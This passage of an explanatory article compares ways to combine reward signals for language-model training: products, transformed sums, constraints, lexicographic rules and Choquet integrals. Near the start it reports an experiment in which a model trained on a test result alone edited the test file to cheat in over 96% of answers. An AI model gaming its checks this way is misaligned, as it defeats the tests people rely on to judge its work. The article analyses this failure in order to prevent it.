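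The choice of formula had little effect on a program repair task. The examples were human repairs, which usually change little code, and the model could learn to make small edits from either reward.

The choice between adding and multiplying the two scores mattered a great deal on an arithmetic task in which the model could cheat by editing the file that tested its answer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a cheating answer always passes the test but has only a 2% chance of looking like an example, while an honest attempt is right 20% of the time and has a 50% chance of looking like one. Adding gives cheating 1.02 and honesty 0.70, while multiplying gives cheating 0.02 and honesty 0.10. In the experiment, training on the product raised true accuracy from 20% to 60%, with cheating in about 1% of answers. Training on the test result alone led to cheating in more than 96%.

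Products can also make learning slow. In a sum, raising the chance of meeting one criterion raises the expected reward at a rate equal to that criterion's weight. In an all-or-nothing group of independent criteria, the rate is the group's weight multiplied by the chance that all the other criteria are met. Suppose three equal criteria together carry 0.3 of the total weight. If two of them are met 20% and 50% of the time, the rate for the third is 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.5, or 0.03, compared with 0.1 in a sum. Once those two are each met 90% of the time, the rate is about 0.24.

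This discourages a model from collecting isolated points, but gives a weak model little to learn from. When the medical study merged all its rewritten groups into one, about two thirds of the sets of answers that GRPO compared had identical rewards, so those sets gave the algorithm no basis for favoring one answer over another.

### Transforming scores before adding them

A milder option is to keep the sum but limit how much an already high score can add. In *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024), Wang, Nagpal and colleagues use

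reward = log σ(r₁ − c₁) + log σ(r₂ − c₂)

where r₁ and r₂ are two Bradley-Terry rewards, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, and c₁ and c₂ are reference levels for the prompt. The term for each attribute approaches zero as its score rises and keeps falling as its score drops.

Suppose response A scores 4 points above the reference for helpfulness and 2 points below it for harmlessness, while response B scores half a point above it on both.

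| | Plain sum | Transformed terms | Transformed sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 2 | −0.02 and −2.13 | −2.15 |
| Response B | 1 | −0.47 and −0.47 | −0.95 |

A has the higher plain sum, but B has the higher transformed sum. Making A more helpful can add at most another 0.02 to its transformed sum, so helpfulness can no longer offset the harm.

Under the Bradley-Terry model, each σ value is the probability that the response beats a reference response on that attribute. Adding the logarithms of these probabilities gives the logarithm of their product, so the reward is the log-probability of beating the reference on both attributes, if the two outcomes are independent. A has a 12% chance of doing so, and B has a 39% chance.

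This is still an additive model, so preventing large trade-offs doesn't always require an interaction. A curved term may be enough.

Wang and colleagues trained models to be helpful and harmless, and reported better results with transformed rewards than with untransformed ones. The separate rewards come from preference data, but the transform and the reference levels are design choices. A good result in training doesn't show that people combine helpfulness and harmlessness this way.

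### Limits and constraints

Developers can instead maximise one reward while keeping another measure within a limit. In *Safe RLHF* (2024), Dai, Pan and colleagues asked people to compare responses for helpfulness and for harmlessness separately. They fitted a reward model to the first set of judgements and a cost model to the second, and then trained a language model to

maximise average reward, subject to average cost ≤ 0.

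To enforce the limit, the algorithm maximises reward − λ × cost and adjusts λ during training. λ rises when the average cost is above the limit, which makes harm count for more, and falls when the average cost is below it. The method assumes that designers can state an acceptable level of harm more easily than they can state how much harm a given gain in helpfulness would justify.

A limit on the average cost still lets low-cost responses to some prompts offset high-cost responses to others. If nine responses have a cost of −1 and a tenth has a cost of 8, the average is −0.1, and the model satisfies the constraint despite one very harmful response. The algorithm also maximises a weighted sum at any given moment, so a constraint can fail in the same way as fixed weights.

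Li and colleagues tested a constraint of this type, adapted from another paper, in their experiment with correctness and brevity. Both models again gave nine-token answers; one solved 14.0% of problems and the other 22.2%. This is evidence against relying on constraints in general, but it doesn't test Safe RLHF, which uses different rewards and a different limit.

### Attributes in order of priority

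A lexicographic rule considers attributes in order of priority. It uses tone, for example, only to decide between responses that are about equally correct. Hüyük, Zame and van der Schaar (2022), in *Inferring Lexicographically-Ordered Rewards from Preferences*, showed how to learn such rules from comparisons that contain errors. For each reward r in the list, they define

P(A is clearly better) = σ(r(A) − r(B) − ε)

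where ε is the smallest difference that matters. The chance that B is clearly better has the same form, and the remaining probability is the chance of a tie. With two rewards,

P(A preferred to B) = P(A clearly better on the first) + P(tie on the first) × P(A clearly better on the second).

Suppose correctness comes first with an ε of 2, and tone second with an ε of 1. If A and B are equally correct, they tie on correctness with probability 0.76, and each is clearly better with probability 0.12. If A's tone is also 3 points better, A is clearly better on tone with probability 0.88. A is then preferred with probability 0.12 + 0.76 × 0.88, or 0.79. If B is instead 5 points more correct, A is preferred with probability at most 0.05, however good its tone, whereas in a weighted sum a large enough advantage in tone would outweigh B's lead in correctness.

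Hüyük and colleagues fitted this lexicographic model and a single reward to simulated judgements of cancer treatments. The simulated expert's first priority was for the average white blood cell count to reach a certain level, and its second was for the tumour to be small. The lexicographic model correctly predicted 92.4% of new preferences, and the single reward 89.1%. The test favours the lexicographic model because the simulated expert followed a rule of exactly that form.

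They also studied how the United States allocated donated livers in 2019, using about 2.5 million comparisons derived from real allocations. In a weighted sum of the patient's need and the expected benefit, a 65-day difference in need counts as much as about 104 days of benefit. In the lexicographic model, which put need first, no benefit could outweigh a difference in need of more than 65 days. This matches the allocation process, in which need determines who gets the first offer and clinicians then decide whether to accept the organ.

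Ignoring small differences can make preferences circular. Suppose tone decides whenever two responses differ by less than 1 in correctness. Response A scores 3 for correctness and 1 for tone, B scores 2.4 and 2, and C scores 1.8 and 3. B beats A on tone and C beats B on tone, but A beats C on correctness. No single reward can represent this cycle, so developers need a training algorithm that handles ordered rewards.

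### Weights for groups of attributes

The Choquet integral gives a weight to every group of attributes, not just to single attributes. *Choquet integral in decision analysis* (Timonin, 2018) discusses its theory and the difficulty of fitting it. For two attributes scored on a common scale, the integral equals the lower score times the weight of the pair, plus the difference between the scores times the weight of the attribute with the higher score.

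Suppose correctness alone has a weight of 0.5, depth alone 0.1 and the pair 1. A response with a correctness of 0.8 and a depth of 0.3 gets

0.3 × 1 + (0.8 − 0.3) × 0.5 = 0.55.

Raising the first response's depth from 0.3 to 0.4 adds 0.05 to its total. A second response with correctness 0.3 and depth 0.8 has a total of 0.35, and raising its depth by 0.1 adds only 0.01. The same increase in depth therefore adds five times as much to the first response's total, which no weighted sum can express.

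Many simpler rules are special cases. If the weight of each group is the sum of its members' weights, the result is an ordinary weighted sum. If only the full group has any weight, the result is the lowest score. Designers can also give correctness a veto by setting the weight of every group without it to zero. In the example, depth alone would get a weight of 0, so the total could never exceed the correctness score.

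This flexibility requires a lot of data because n attributes need 2ⁿ − 2 weights, which is 30 for HelpSteer2's five attributes and 524,286 for ArmoRM's 19. Analysts often keep only the terms for single attributes and pairs, which leaves 5 single terms and 10 pair terms for five attributes.

The formula also assumes that scores on different attributes are comparable, so that a 4 for correctness means the same level of satisfaction as a 4 for tone. Timonin criticises a study of hotel reviews for assuming this about star ratings. An analyst can avoid the assumption by fitting a curve for each attribute along with the group weights, but this makes the optimisation much harder, and it may not find the best solution. If the attributes don't interact, even unlimited data won't determine the weights, because changing the curves can cancel out any change in the weights.

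### What rankings of AI responses have determined

| Rule | Fitted to human judgements of AI responses | Set by designers or fitted to other data |
|---|---|---|
| Product or gate | Nothing in the studies described here | The formula and which attribute comes first |
| Transformed sum | The separate rewards | The transform and the reference levels |
| Constraint | Reward and cost | The limit |
| Lexicographic rule | Nothing in Hüyük and colleagues' study | Rewards and thresholds, fitted to simulated treatments and liver allocation |
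| Choquet integral | Nothing in Timonin's examples | Group weights, fitted to hotel reviews in one example |

Human rankings could help to choose between a sum and a gate. With yes-or-no scores for correctness and brevity, an analyst could fit

reward = w₁ × correctness + w₂ × brevity + w₃ × correctness × brevity.

Setting w₃ to zero gives the sum, and setting w₂ to zero gives the gate. If brief answers win 65% of the time among correct responses and 50% among wrong ones, w₂ is 0 and w₃ is 0.62, which supports the gate.

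The formula that best fits people's rankings may still be a bad one to train on. If people prefer short wrong answers to long wrong ones, w₂ is positive, and a model trained on the fitted reward can again earn points by being brief and wrong. Developers who use a gate anyway deliberately ignore that preference so that a model can't gain reward by shortening its wrong answers.
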